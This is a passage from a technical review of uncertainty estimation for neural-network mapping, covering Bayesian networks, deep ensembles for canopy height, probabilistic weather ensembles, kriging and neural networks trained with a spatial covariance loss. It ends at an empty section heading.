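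Amouzou and Lee then applied the simulation settings to land surface temperatures measured by NASA's Terra satellite on 1 July 2025. The area included much of mainland Greece and had 215,941 cells of 1 km. They fitted the models to 30,000 randomly chosen cells. Nominal 95% intervals from the network version with a predicted data variance covered about 99% of held-out cells. Those from the spatial regression covered 99.8% and were nearly four times as wide. For a surface at 40 °C, intervals from the network with 135 basis functions were about 3.5 °C wide, and those from the regression were about 13.5 °C wide.

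The network's intervals were clearly more useful, but they were wider than necessary, so the settings did not transfer perfectly. The held-out cells were also scattered at random among the training cells. About one cell in seven was used for fitting, so a typical test cell was between 1 and 2 km from a training cell, and good coverage at that distance is little evidence of good coverage across a large cloud-covered gap. The search is slow for large networks because it requires training a new network for each pair of dropout rate and weight decay. For ECHOSAT, each network would take about a week to train.

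### Comparisons on geographic data

Bayesian neural networks are still uncommon in mapping. Yadav, Nascetti and Ban (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for EO Regression Tasks*, describe ensembles as the most widely used method for satellite data and cite only a corn yield study and an image classification study for Bayesian neural networks. In a 2023 summary of earlier benchmarks, most of them not geographic, He and Jiang wrote that dropout tended to be less well calibrated than other methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Neural Multivariate Geostatistics* (2026) similarly reports that its dropout-based intervals for a spatial process covered somewhat too few values, possibly because of the variational approximation.

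*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) compared variational inference, dropout and ensembles with a standard network for predicting the next day's fire danger. All three had a higher F1 score than the standard network. This score combines the share of predicted fires that occurred with the share of actual fires that the model predicted. Variational inference with a predicted data variance produced the largest gain, 2.3%. Without that variance, dropout scored 0.773 and the ensemble 0.777. Adding model uncertainty helped more than adding data uncertainty.

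These gains in accuracy are modest. Averaging many predictions usually improves accuracy whether or not their spread measures uncertainty well, so a better F1 score does not show that fires occur in about 70% of the cases where the model predicts a 70% probability. The difference between dropout and the ensemble is also too small to determine which one a fire service should use.

### What a prior on weights means for a map

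Even an exact posterior is only as good as its prior and likelihood. In kriging, the prior is easy to interpret because a statistician chooses a covariance function whose parameters set how much values vary and over what distance they are related. Fuentes and Patterson (2026), in *From Kriging to Spatial AI*, describe kriging as Bayesian prediction with such a prior. They emphasise that its uncertainty depends on the locations of the observations as well as their number.

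A prior on weights also implies a distribution over maps, because each draw of the weights produces a map, but the connection is hard to see. It is clearest for the last layer. Let h(x) be the list of features that the earlier layers compute from the input x, and let the prediction be a weighted sum of those features. If the last layer's weights have covariance matrix Σ, the predictions at two pixels have covariance

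h(x)ᵀ Σ h(x′)

Distance does not appear in this formula. If the inputs are satellite images without coordinates, predictions for two spruce stands 1,000 km apart with the same pixel values are perfectly correlated, while predictions for a lake and the forest beside it may be almost uncorrelated. This is reasonable for errors that come from misreading a type of forest. But such a network cannot represent the possibility that the same image goes with taller trees in one country than in another, and its uncertainty does not grow with distance from the labelled locations unless the images change too.

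A Bayesian network can also do little to flag the error for a 60 m tropical forest whose saturated image looks like that of a 35 m forest. Every set of weights that fits the training labels will predict about 35 m for it. Because the predictions agree, the estimated model uncertainty is small, and a better approximation of the posterior would not change that. A Bayesian network can flag inputs that differ from the training data, but not inputs that resemble the training data and have a different correct answer.

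Giving the network coordinates allows its uncertainty to depend on location, but the standard prior is then a poor fit for deep networks. In *Spatial Bayesian Neural Networks*, Zammit-Mangion, Kaminski and colleagues (2023) drew all weights from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and plotted the resulting functions of a one-dimensional location. The curves varied with one layer but became almost flat as the number of layers rose to eight. In a deep network, this prior therefore implies that the quantity hardly changes from place to place. Plenty of labels can override the prior, but it strongly influences the map where labels are scarce.

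### Spatial Bayesian neural networks

Zammit-Mangion and colleagues first choose a spatial process, which is a probability distribution over whole maps, such as a Gaussian process with a given covariance function. They then find a prior on the network's weights that produces this distribution.

The network takes a location s and passes it through an embedding layer of 225 bell-shaped functions on a 15 by 15 grid. The k-th function, centred at ξₖ, is

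exp(−(‖s − ξₖ‖ / τ)²)

so it is 1 at its centre and falls towards 0 with distance. These 225 numbers tell the later layers which parts of the map are nearby. In some versions the prior for each weight also varies over the map, which lets the process be smooth in one region and rough in another.

To tune the prior, a computer draws about a thousand sets of weights from it, each of which gives a map on a 64 by 64 grid, and simulates the same number of maps from the chosen process. A second network then learns a function φ of a map whose average differs as much as possible between the two groups, subject to a limit on how steeply φ can change. The largest difference is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. The computer adjusts the means and standard deviations in the prior to reduce this distance, and repeats the cycle until the distance stops falling.

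For a Gaussian process with the same covariance everywhere, an ordinary Bayesian network was at a distance of 107 from the target after tuning, and a network with the embedding layer was at 4.2. Each prior had only 16 tunable parameters. When the covariance changed across the map, the simple spatial version failed, with a distance of 96 compared with the ordinary network's 40. Letting the prior vary over the map reduced the distance to 6.7. Giving every weight its own varying prior reduced it to 0.95 but required 5.6 million tunable parameters for a network with 12,361 weights. For a skewed (lognormal) process, the best spatial version reached 0.69. An ordinary network reached 9.1, close to another spatial version's 8.4, but its maps looked nothing like the target, so the distance alone is not a sufficient check.

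Zammit-Mangion and colleagues next predicted a simulated map from noisy readings, approximating the posterior by sampling. With 100 readings, the CRPS was 0.061 for the true Gaussian process, 0.067 for the tuned spatial network and 0.112 for an ordinary network with the standard prior. With 5,000 readings, the scores were 0.004, 0.005 and 0.007, so the absolute differences were tiny. The ordinary network lacked both the embedding layer and the tuned prior, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

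The sampler ran four chains of 300,000 steps and kept 800 draws, which took just under an hour. At several locations these draws were equivalent to only 50 to 400 independent ones, and the predicted variances were slightly too large. An hour is a long time for a problem that kriging solves directly. But sampling took about as long for a process used to model extremes, for which a standard package needed several hours to produce 30 draws from 50 readings and could not produce any from 100 or more. On that problem the tuned network's CRPS was 0.102, compared with 0.094 for the true model and 0.120 for the ordinary network.

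The approach is promising mainly for processes like that one, which are easy to simulate but hard to predict with. Tuning needs many example maps, and most mapmakers have only one incomplete map. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues suggest that daily maps of a variable such as sea-surface temperature could serve as examples. All their tests used simulated data, and none included other inputs such as satellite images. They also had no ready method for predicting with the versions whose priors vary over the map, which are the versions needed for spatially heterogeneous data. A network tuned to the wrong process would presumably give misleading intervals, as kriging does with the wrong covariance function.

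### Repeated readings and false precision

The usual likelihood treats the labels as independent. Suppose a team estimates a region's average canopy height from 50 sites, whose heights have a standard deviation of 5 m. With a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation of the average is 5/√50 = 0.71 m. If the team instead takes ten nearly identical readings at each site, and the likelihood treats all 500 as independent, the posterior standard deviation falls to 5/√500 = 0.22 m. This is about a third of the earlier value, although the extra readings add almost no information.

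The same thing happens in any linear regression with a flat prior. Its coefficients have posterior covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where each row of X holds the inputs for one observation and σ² is the noise variance. Repeating every row ten times multiplies XᵀX by ten and divides every standard deviation by √10. A neural network's posterior has no such formula, but repeating the data also multiplies its log-likelihood by ten, so the posterior becomes narrower and the prior has less influence. Approximating the posterior more accurately doesn't help, because even a perfect sampler would draw from this overconfident posterior.

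A nominal 90% interval for the regional average would contain the true value only about 40% of the time. The usual test, which checks coverage at individual sites, would not reveal this because the variation between sites is much larger than the uncertainty of the average. The 90% interval for the height at a single new site is ±8.3 m with the correct posterior and ±8.2 m with the overconfident one. A map can therefore have good coverage pixel by pixel while the intervals for a country's mean height or total forest carbon are far too narrow.

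Real readings are rarely identical. If the ten readings at each site had a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 91, and treating all 500 readings as independent would make the standard deviation too small by a factor of 2.3. GEDI shots along one track are probably partly correlated too, since they share position errors and often cross the same stand.

When the groups are obvious, the easiest remedy is to average the readings at each site and use the 50 averages as labels. Another is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, here 1/10 for identical readings or 91/500 = 0.18 for the partly correlated ones. This gives the regional average the right precision but cannot be right for everything the network estimates, because shared errors make averages less certain and differences more certain, while a single power widens the uncertainty of both. The likelihood has to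 include the correlations between the labels to get both right.

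## Ensembles of networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that usually share a design and training data but start from different random weights. The spread of their predictions is a measure of model uncertainty.

### How a deep ensemble works

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) describe what is now the standard method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. The method uses several copies (they suggest five) of a network that outputs a mean and a variance. Each copy starts from its own random weights and trains separately on all the labels, in its own random order, with the Gaussian loss. They also tried training each copy on a random resample of the data, but this gave worse results, probably because such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

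For a given pixel, the m-th of M networks predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². The ensemble's prediction is the average of the means, μ̄, and its total variance is

(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

As with a Bayesian network, the average predicted variance across the ensemble's members estimates data uncertainty, and the spread of their predicted means estimates model uncertainty. This decomposition holds for any distributions with a mean and a variance, and *Fully Heteroscedastic Count Regression with Deep Double Poisson Networks* (2024) applies it to counts.

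Suppose five networks predict canopy heights of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 m for a pixel, each with a standard deviation of 3 m. The average of their variances is 9 m². The predictions differ from their mean of 20 m by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 m, so the variance between networks is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2 m². The total variance is 9 + 2 = 11 m², which gives a standard deviation of 3.3 m. If the combined prediction is treated as Gaussian, its 90% interval is 20 ± 5.5 m, compared with ± 4.9 m for a single network.

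People sometimes skip the variance output, train five ordinary networks and report only the spread of their predictions. Here that would give a standard deviation of 1.4 m and a 90% interval of ± 2.3 m. If the right total variance is 11 m², this interval would contain only about half of new labels. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this method did worse than learning the variance on a simple curve.

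Five networks also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the spread over a very large number of networks were 2, the spread over five would usually be between 0.3 and 3.8. This imprecision has little effect for this pixel, because the total standard deviation would still be between 3.0 and 3.6 m, but it matters much more where model uncertainty is the larger part of the total.

### Why ensembles often beat cheaper approximations

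Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles of five networks with published results for Monte Carlo dropout on ten standard regression datasets. The ensembles had better average likelihood on eight of the ten, though several of the differences were small. They had worse RMSE on eight, which the team attributes to training for likelihood instead of squared error. Some of the gain in likelihood probably came from having the networks predict a variance for each input, since the dropout results assumed the same noise for all inputs.

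A second experiment is better evidence about model uncertainty. The team trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them letters, so every answer was wrong. As they added networks, the ensemble became less confident about the letters, while dropout remained very confident about some of them. *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (2020) cites later work in which ensembles also tended to outperform dropout and were more robust when test data differed from training data.

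Ensembles probably work well because networks with different random starts can end up at different peaks of the posterior, whose predictions agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. Approximations that need less computation usually describe only one peak. Researchers disagree about whether ensembles are Bayesian. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call their method a non-Bayesian alternative, while others consider it a good approximation to averaging over the posterior.

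Training an ensemble of five networks takes five times the computation of training one, but the first few networks provide most of the benefit. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the error rate was 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

### When the networks are wrong together

In the experiment with letters, the networks agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. Their agreement depended on how similar the image was to the training data, not on whether the answer was right. The same applies to the saturated image of a 60 m forest, because each network has learned to associate such images with heights of about 35 m.

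Each network's error is the sum of a part that all the networks share and a part of its own. Suppose the shared part has a variance of 16 m² (a standard deviation of 4 m) and the individual part has a variance of 2 m². The error in the average of five networks then has a variance of 16 + 2/5 = 16.4 m², but the spread between the networks reflects only the individual part. Training another 95 networks would reduce the variance to 16.02 m², and the spread would still not reveal the shared part.

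Some shared errors come from the labels. If GEDI overestimates heights on steep slopes, every network learns to do so. Other shared errors come from the training method. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) shows an ensemble in which every member fitted part of a curve badly and treated the misfit as noise, although the same design could fit that part when trained with a fixed variance. Averaging does not correct this error, but each member can be trained with a method that prevents the variance estimate from worsening the fit of the mean.

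The choice of places to measure is a third cause, and varying the random start does not measure its effect. In linear regression, for example, the squared error has a single minimum, so every random start leads to the same coefficients and the spread is zero, even with only a few labels. Neural networks do vary with the start, but that variation does not measure how much the map would change if GEDI had crossed different forests. Training each network on a different set of regions would capture some of this, but would leave less data for each network. Resampling single GEDI shots would capture less, because most of the omitted shots would have near neighbours in the resample.

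He and Jiang likewise warn that ensembles can be overconfident far from the training samples.

### Ensembles for canopy height

Nico Lang and co-workers applied ensembles to canopy height estimation in two steps. The first, *Global canopy height regression and uncertainty estimation from GEDI LIDAR waveforms*, uses ten networks that each predict a height and a variance from the curve of energy that GEDI records for one pulse. The labels are heights measured by lasers on aircraft for 68,483 pulses.

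To check calibration, the team used random folds, grouped the test pulses by predicted standard deviation, and computed the RMSE in each group. The RMSE matched the predicted standard deviation well; for example, it was about 3.5 m where the ensemble predicted 3.5 m. Most of the predicted variance was data uncertainty.

The team also held out whole regions for testing. The RMSE was 2.5 m in Europe, 3.2 m in Australia and 3.1 m in both Africa and the tropics, all lower than the 3.6 m for random folds. But the average error was larger. Predictions were 0.7 m too high in Europe and 0.9 m too low in the other three regions, compared with 0.3 m too low for random folds. Shared errors of this size matter mainly for regional averages. More than half the labels came from North America and none came from South America or East Asia, so these tests don't cover the Amazon.

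*A high-resolution canopy height model of the Earth* (2022) presents a global map that was published in its final form in 2023. Lang, Jetz and colleagues used five networks to predict canopy height from Sentinel-2 images and geographical coordinates. For each place, they took images from ten dates and passed each image to one network chosen at random. The map took about 27,000 GPU-hours, and running all five networks on every image would have taken roughly five times as long. Because each image went to only one network, the spread of predictions at a pixel reflects both disagreement between networks and differences between images.

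Lang and colleagues report that calibration varied between biomes (broad types of ecosystem such as tundra or mangrove) and suggest recalibrating the uncertainties for the region of interest. Estimated heights were about 2.5 m too high on average in mangroves, tundra and tropical coniferous forest. Calibration also got worse for standard deviations below 4 m when the team merged the estimates from different dates, giving more weight to those with a smaller predicted variance. This weighting may favour dates whose variance a network has underestimated, which could explain the worse calibration.

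The predicted uncertainty was high in Alaska and north-western Canada, although the trees there are fairly low. Both regions lie north of GEDI's range, and Lang and colleagues think the training data did not include such conditions. The coordinates may have contributed, since no training labels came from those latitudes and the networks could extrapolate differently.

Discarding the 20% of predictions with the highest uncertainty reduced the RMSE from 6.0 to 5.2 m. The uncertainties are therefore useful for ranking pixels, but this doesn't show that they are calibrated, since halving every standard deviation would make the intervals far too narrow without changing the ranking. Schrödter and colleagues found that this map's 90% intervals had only 64% coverage, which may be partly due to a difference in labels, because Lang's team trained on heights it had derived itself from GEDI's curves.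 Even so, Schrödter and colleagues knew of no other large-scale canopy height study that provided uncertainty estimates.

### Weights that vary by location

A plain average gives every member the same weight everywhere. This is sensible for networks that differ only in their random start, but not for models with different inputs and designs, one of which may be better in cities and another in the countryside. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Spatially Adaptive Ensemble Learning with Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, let the weights change over the map. At location x, model k has the weight

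ωₖ(x) = exp(wₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ(x))

where each wₖ is a smooth random surface, specifically a Gaussian process. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and nearby places have similar weights.

Weights alone cannot correct an error that all the models share. If the models predict between 18 and 22 m and the truth is 26 m, every weighted average is too low. Li and colleagues therefore add a second smooth surface for the remaining error. The uncertainty of this surface grows with distance from the observations. A third part allows the noise to be skewed and to vary across the map.

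They tested this on a simulated surface with sharp local bumps, combining four simple statistical models (not neural networks). The training points lay in a square, and the test points lay in a larger square containing it. The table below shows the coverage of the 95% intervals with 1,000 training points. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that the test points were spread evenly, which would put 64% of them inside the training square.

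| Method | Inside training square | Whole test square | Outside training square (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 95.7% | 90.7% | 82% |
| Varying weights alone | 94.6% | 85.7% | 70% |
| Varying weights and error surface | 95.2% | 88.5% | 77% |
| Full method | 96.3% | 93.4% | 88% |

Inside the training square, all four methods had coverage close to 95%. Outside it, varying weights alone did worse than fixed weights, because the varying weights had been fitted to local conditions that no longer applied. Only the full method did better than fixed weights there, and its coverage was still below 95%. The full method's intervals were typically less than half as wide as the fixed-weight ensemble's inside the square, but they widened outside it, whereas the fixed-weight intervals hardly changed.

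Li and colleagues then combined three published maps of fine-particle pollution in eastern New England for 2011, using 51 monitors and holding out clusters of them in turn. The 95% intervals covered the measurements at 48 monitors with fixed weights, 48 with varying weights alone and 49 with the best-scoring version of the full method. A difference of one monitor is too small to favor any of them. Their simulation supports the method better, but how much the method helps on a real map is still unknown.

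### Weather forecasts as whole fields

The variance outputs of a canopy height ensemble describe each pixel separately. Drawing a random height for every pixel from its own distribution would produce speckle that does not resemble a real forest. Weather forecasters need realistic spatial patterns, because a flood forecast depends on whether heavy rain falls on a whole river basin at once. Their networks therefore generate complete maps, or fields, each showing one possible state of the atmosphere.

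GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, is a diffusion model. The developers add random noise to real weather fields and train a network to remove it, given the weather in the preceding hours. To make a forecast, the network starts with pure noise over the whole globe and removes it in steps until a plausible field for 12 hours ahead remains. That field becomes the input for the next 12 hours, and so on for 15 days. Different starting noise leads to a different forecast. Because the network learned from whole fields, it reproduces which values occur together, such as low pressure with strong winds around it. When a storm's position is uncertain, a network trained on squared error would predict a weak, blurred storm spread over all its possible positions.

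Removing noise step by step is slow. The ensemble version of AIFS, the AI forecasting system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and Google's FGN instead produce each forecast step directly. They take random numbers as an extra input and train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For two forecasts x₁ and x₂ and an outcome y, a common version of the score is

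(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) / 2 − |x₁ − x₂| / 2

If both forecasts are 16 °C, the score is 1 when the outcome is 15 °C and 5 when it is 21 °C. If the forecasts are 14 and 18 °C, the scores for the same two outcomes are 0 and 3, so some spread improves the score. Too much spread makes the score worse on average, because both random forecasts often land far from the outcome on the same side.

This score evaluates each location separately, yet the resulting fields have realistic spatial dependence. In FGN, this seems to be because a single set of 32 random numbers affects the whole globe. The network cannot give each location its own noise, and the easiest way to get millions of local distributions right with so few numbers is to vary the weather in large, coherent patterns. FGN also combines four separately trained networks to account for model uncertainty, as a deep ensemble does.

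### Comparing spread with error

The usual calibration test for such forecasts compares the ensemble's spread with the error of its mean. Suppose the outcome and the M members are all independent draws from one distribution with variance v. The expected variance among the members is v. The error of their mean has variance v + v/M, because both the outcome and the mean are random. The ratio

√((M + 1)/M) × spread / RMSE

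should therefore be about 1, where the spread is the square root of the average variance among members. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) gives a weaker condition that is enough: the outcome must be exchangeable with the members as far as means, variances and correlations are concerned. Below 1, the ensemble is too narrow, and above 1 it is too wide, provided there is little bias. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) uses an equivalent correction for ensemble size. With 50 members it is only 1%, but with five it is almost 10%.

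For example, an ensemble of 50 members with a spread of 2 °C and an RMSE of 2.5 °C has a ratio of 0.81. If the errors were Gaussian, its 90% intervals would contain about 81% of outcomes.

The best global models now have ratios close to 1. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026) reports that its model, ASTRA, had a ratio of 0.90 after one day and 1.00 after 15 days, averaged over eight variables. ASTRA beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 98% of the combinations of variable and lead time, in both CRPS and the RMSE of the mean. On 85% of combinations, its CRPS was statistically indistinguishable from GenCast's. Google reported in 2025 that FGN was better than GenCast on nearly all variables and lead times. Extremes are a harder test because the training data contain few of them, but *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction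 models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports an advantage there too.

Errors in the starting conditions are a common reason for a low ratio. In *HealDA* (2026), the forecasts all began from a single estimate of the current weather and had a much lower ratio than ECMWF's ensemble, whose members begin from slightly different states. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes an ensemble that estimates the current weather and forecasts future weather. Its ratios were 0.43 to 0.68 for the current weather and 0.91 to 1.10 after one day. The ratio also depends on the reference data. Measured against ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, the physics-based ensemble had a ratio of 1.97 for near-surface temperature after one day, which partly reflects differences between ERA5 and ECMWF's own estimate of the weather.

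Local rain forecasts do much worse. The radar-based ensemble in *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) had a ratio of about 0.43 at every lead time. According to the paper, such narrow spreads are common in this kind of forecast.

An ensemble can have a ratio near 1 at each pixel and still get the spatial dependence wrong. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) turns networks built for single forecasts into ensembles by randomly changing their weights. The spread was well calibrated at each pixel, but for the whole-map average ten days ahead, the ratio was 3.2 for one network and 2.5 for another. Each changed set of weights had shifted the entire map up or down by a nearly constant amount, so the members' averages differed far too much. Three networks trained as probabilistic models, including the AIFS ensemble, had lower ratios. Anyone who needs regional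 averages should therefore run the test on regional averages too.

### What weather has that most mapping lacks

Weather forecasters can check tomorrow's forecast within two days, using measurements from thousands of stations. A year gives them hundreds of forecasts to test, although forecasts for consecutive days are not independent. A canopy height map for 2020 may never get a comparable check. Sialelli and colleagues describe a growing number of maps released without adequate validation.

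Weather models also have far more complete training data than forest height models. ERA5 combines past observations with a physical model to give hourly values on a global grid back to 1940, and GenCast was trained on four decades of it. Developers can therefore train a network on complete examples of what it has to produce. GEDI measures only scattered footprints, which don't directly show how the true heights across a whole forest vary together. Airborne laser surveys provide complete fields, but only for a small part of the world. ERA5 also has errors, especially for rain, so a model that matches it perfectly would still be wrong in places.

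Ensemble weather forecasting is much older than neural weather models. ECMWF has run an ensemble since 1992, so forecasters already had agreed scores, a strong physics-based system to compare against, and users who expected probabilities. A developer who publishes only a single forecast therefore omits the spread that the existing service provides, whereas teams that publish canopy height maps have no such service to be compared with.

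Because weather models have these advantages, their success is limited evidence of how well ensembles work for other maps. Weather networks predict new days in places where they were trained on decades of data, but canopy height networks often predict for forests where nobody has measured a tree. Nobody can compute a spread-to-error ratio in those forests.

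## Joining a network to a spatial covariance model

Neural networks that forecast weather can learn which errors tend to occur together from decades of complete fields. Most mapmakers have only scattered labels, so they need to describe this dependence with a covariance function, a formula for how strongly values at two locations vary together. Many geography-informed methods don't model this dependence. They use location to improve a prediction but return only one value per place.

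### Methods that use location to improve one prediction

In 2024, Li and colleagues set out a research programme for geospatial AI that includes most of these methods. Some networks take coordinates as inputs, or a location embedding, which is a longer list of numbers computed from the coordinates. Other methods account for spatial heterogeneity. One uses a statistical scan to find where relationships change, divides the study area there, and trains a separate network for each part. The programme also covers geography-informed training and validation, such as using OpenStreetMap to label buildings in aerial images, or choosing between random and spatial cross-validation. Better validation gives a more accurate estimate of error for a whole map, but it does not produce an interval for any pixel.

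A method can depend heavily on geography without estimating uncertainty. *Tobler's First Law in GeoAI* (Li, Hsu and Hu, 2021) presents a way to find craters on Mars without drawing a box around each one in the training images. The only labels are the number of craters in each image, which take less than 5% of the time that drawing boxes would. The network turns an image into a grid of features and reads the grid as a sequence in four orders: along the rows, along the columns, and both in reverse. A component designed to separate words in speech then learns where the craters are in each sequence. The method relies on Tobler's first law of geography, that near things are more related than distant things, because neighbours along a row stay next to each other in the sequence. The output is a class and a box for each crater, with no range for the crater's position or size.

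Location can help indirectly with uncertainty. If coordinates make the predictions more accurate, the residuals shrink, and a network with a variance output can learn to predict larger variances in the mountains than on the plain. Separate regional networks can do the same, although each has fewer labels and therefore more model uncertainty. But these variances describe each pixel separately. A method has to model how errors vary together if it is to adjust a prediction when a sensor 1 km away has just recorded a value far higher than predicted, or to estimate whether the errors of neighbouring pixels will cancel in a regional average.

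### Kriging

Kriging is the oldest method that does this. As Fuentes and Patterson recount, Krige showed in 1951 that miners could estimate ore grades better by using the association between nearby samples, and Matheron later supplied the theory. In the simplest version one knows the mean μ at every location and the covariance function C. Let Y be the list of readings, Σ the matrix of covariances between them, and c₀ the list of covariances between each reading and the unknown value at a new location s₀. The prediction is

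μ(s₀) + c₀ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (Y − μ)

and its variance is

C(s₀, s₀) − c₀ᵀ Σ⁻¹ c₀

The prediction is the mean plus a weighted sum of the readings' deviations from their own means. The variance is its value without any readings minus the part that the readings explain.

Suppose the quantity has a variance of 1 everywhere, the correlation between two locations d km apart is exp(−d/10), and there is one exact reading. For a prediction d km from the reading, the weight on the reading's deviation from the mean is exp(−d/10), and the prediction variance is 1 − exp(−2d/10). At 1 km, the weight is 0.90 and the variance is 0.18. At 10 km, they are 0.37 and 0.86. At 30 km, they are 0.05 and 0.998, so the prediction is close to the mean and almost as uncertain as it would be without the reading.

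Kriging also accounts for redundancy between readings. A second reading 1 km from the new location, on the opposite side from the first, lowers the variance from 0.18 to 0.10. If the second reading is also 1 km from the new location but only 100 m from the first, the variance barely falls below 0.18, because the two readings carry nearly the same information.

Geostatisticians add a term called the nugget to account for errors in the readings. If the error variance is 0.25, then after one reading 1 km away, the variance is 0.35 for the true value at the new location and 0.60 for a new reading there. Fuentes and Patterson point out that the nugget can also include real variation over distances shorter than the spacing of the data, which belongs in the interval for the true value too. Anyone modelling canopy height therefore has to decide how much of the nugget is GEDI's error and how much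 is real variation in height between neighbouring trees.

### What the kriging variance leaves out

The readings Y appear in the formula for the prediction but not in the formula for the variance. Five air-quality monitors at fixed locations give the same variance whether their readings nearly agree or differ wildly. This is correct for a Gaussian process with a known covariance function. It is less plausible for fine-particle pollution (PM2.5), whose concentrations are positive and skewed, with occasional very high values. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) warn in *DeepKriging* that the kriging variance is often too optimistic for non-Gaussian data.

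In practice, the covariance function is also an estimate. Analysts usually start with the empirical variogram, which is half the average squared difference between pairs of readings about h km apart. If the mean and variance are constant, this estimates C(0) − C(h), and the analyst fits a smooth curve to it. The estimate depends on the trend, the sampling design and measurement error, and it can be imprecise at distances with few pairs.

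The standard formula for prediction variance treats the fitted correlation curve as exact. Suppose the fitted correlation is exp(−d/10) but the true one is exp(−d/5). With one reading 1 km away, the formula gives a variance of 0.18, but the actual prediction error has a variance of 0.34. A nominal 90% interval would then contain the true value about 77% of the time. A Bayesian analysis can average over plausible covariance functions instead of using one. Fuentes and Patterson recommend this particularly when the data do not determine the range or smoothness well.

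The same 77% can arise even when the fitted function is right on average. Kriging usually assumes stationarity, meaning that the covariance between two locations depends only on their separation. If correlations fade over 10 km on a plain but over 5 km in the mountains, a function fitted to the plain gives intervals that are too narrow in the mountains. A variogram computed over the whole area mixes the two, so its intervals tend to be too wide on the plain and too narrow in the mountains. Dependence can also vary with direction; pollution, for example, may be more strongly correlated along the prevailing wind than across it.

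### Kriging a network's residuals

Traditional kriging often uses a linear regression for the mean. The simplest hybrid replaces that regression with a neural network. One trains the network as usual, computes its residuals at the labelled locations, fits a covariance function to them, and predicts the residual everywhere else by kriging. The final map is the network's prediction plus the kriged residual, and the prediction interval comes from the kriging variance. Lahssini and colleagues used this approach to map canopy height in French Guiana.

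The interval covers uncertainty in the residual but not in the network. Retraining the network from a different random start could lower its predicted heights in an unsampled valley by 3 m, and the kriging variance would not include that difference unless similar errors appeared in the residuals.

Residuals from the training labels cause a more serious problem. Fuentes and Patterson note that a mean model that is too flexible can absorb dependence that belongs in the residual process, and a large neural network is very flexible. If it fits every training label exactly, all the residuals are zero, and the kriging variance is zero everywhere. If the residuals instead have a standard deviation of 3 m on the training labels but 6 m at new locations, a nominal 90% interval far from any label would contain the true value only about 59% of the time.

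The covariance function should therefore come from residuals on labels that were not used to train the network. One can divide the map into regions, train a network with each region held out in turn, and collect the held-out residuals. But it would be wrong to krige these residuals and add them to the prediction of a final network trained on all the labels. Training on those labels has already corrected part of the same errors, so adding the kriged residuals would correct them twice. Using one set of labels to train the network and another to estimate the covariance and do the kriging avoids this problem. French Guiana has two million usable GEDI labels, so setting some aside is easy, but a country with a few hundred air-quality monitors would lose a good deal of accuracy by splitting them.

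### Covariance in the training loss

Zhan and Datta (2023), in *Neural networks for geospatial data*, train the network and the covariance model together. Their method, NN-GLS, treats each label as f(X) + ε, where the network f turns inputs such as weather into a mean and ε is a Gaussian process. The loss is

(1/n) (Y − f)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (Y − f)

which is known as generalised least squares. If the errors are independent and equally variable, it reduces to ordinary squared error.

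Suppose the errors in two neighbouring labels have a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9. The sum of squared residuals is 8 whether the residuals are 2 and 2 or 2 and −2. Weighting the residuals by the inverse covariance matrix changes the sum to 4.2 in the first case and 80 in the second. Because the covariance model assumes that neighbouring errors are alike, training penalises the network lightly for missing a regional anomaly and heavily for missing a difference between two neighbouring places.

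Inverting the full matrix Σ takes computation proportional to n³, which is too much for most datasets, so Zhan and Datta condition each location on a limited number of nearest neighbours. For each label, they predict the residual by kriging from its neighbours' residuals, subtract that prediction, and divide by the kriging standard deviation. The transformed residuals are nearly independent, so the network can train on small batches with ordinary squared error. They also update the parameters of the covariance function during training. About 20 neighbours were enough to come close to the full covariance, and the method handled hundreds of thousands of simulated observations within an hour on one processor.

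To predict at a new location, NN-GLS adds the kriged residual to the network's output and computes the prediction interval from the kriging variance, which assumes that the trained network and the estimated covariance parameters are exact. Zhan and Datta provide a separate bootstrap for uncertainty about the function f, but the prediction interval does not include that uncertainty. The residuals also come from training labels, so overfitting could make the intervals too narrow here too, although the loss makes the network less likely to absorb spatial patterns. This did little harm in their simulations, where accuracy was almost the same with estimated covariance parameters as with the true ones.

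Zhan and Datta tested NN-GLS on PM2.5 in the mainland United States, with six weather variables as inputs. The data for 18 June 2022 covered 719 grid cells, each about 32 km across. They divided the country into 36 blocks and held out six at a time, one from each row and column. NN-GLS and a random forest that uses the same kind of loss had the lowest errors. They describe the coverage of NN-GLS's 95% intervals as near nominal, both in simulations and on PM2.5 data from three days, but plot it without giving exact figures. The random forest's coverage was slightly too low.

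On two of those days the residuals were more sharply peaked than a Gaussian distribution, so the good coverage did not depend on the assumptions holding exactly. However, further simulations with the wrong covariance function measured prediction accuracy, not interval coverage. A single covariance function for the whole country could also give good average coverage while its intervals were too wide in the flat Midwest and too narrow around western valleys.

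### Spatial basis functions as inputs

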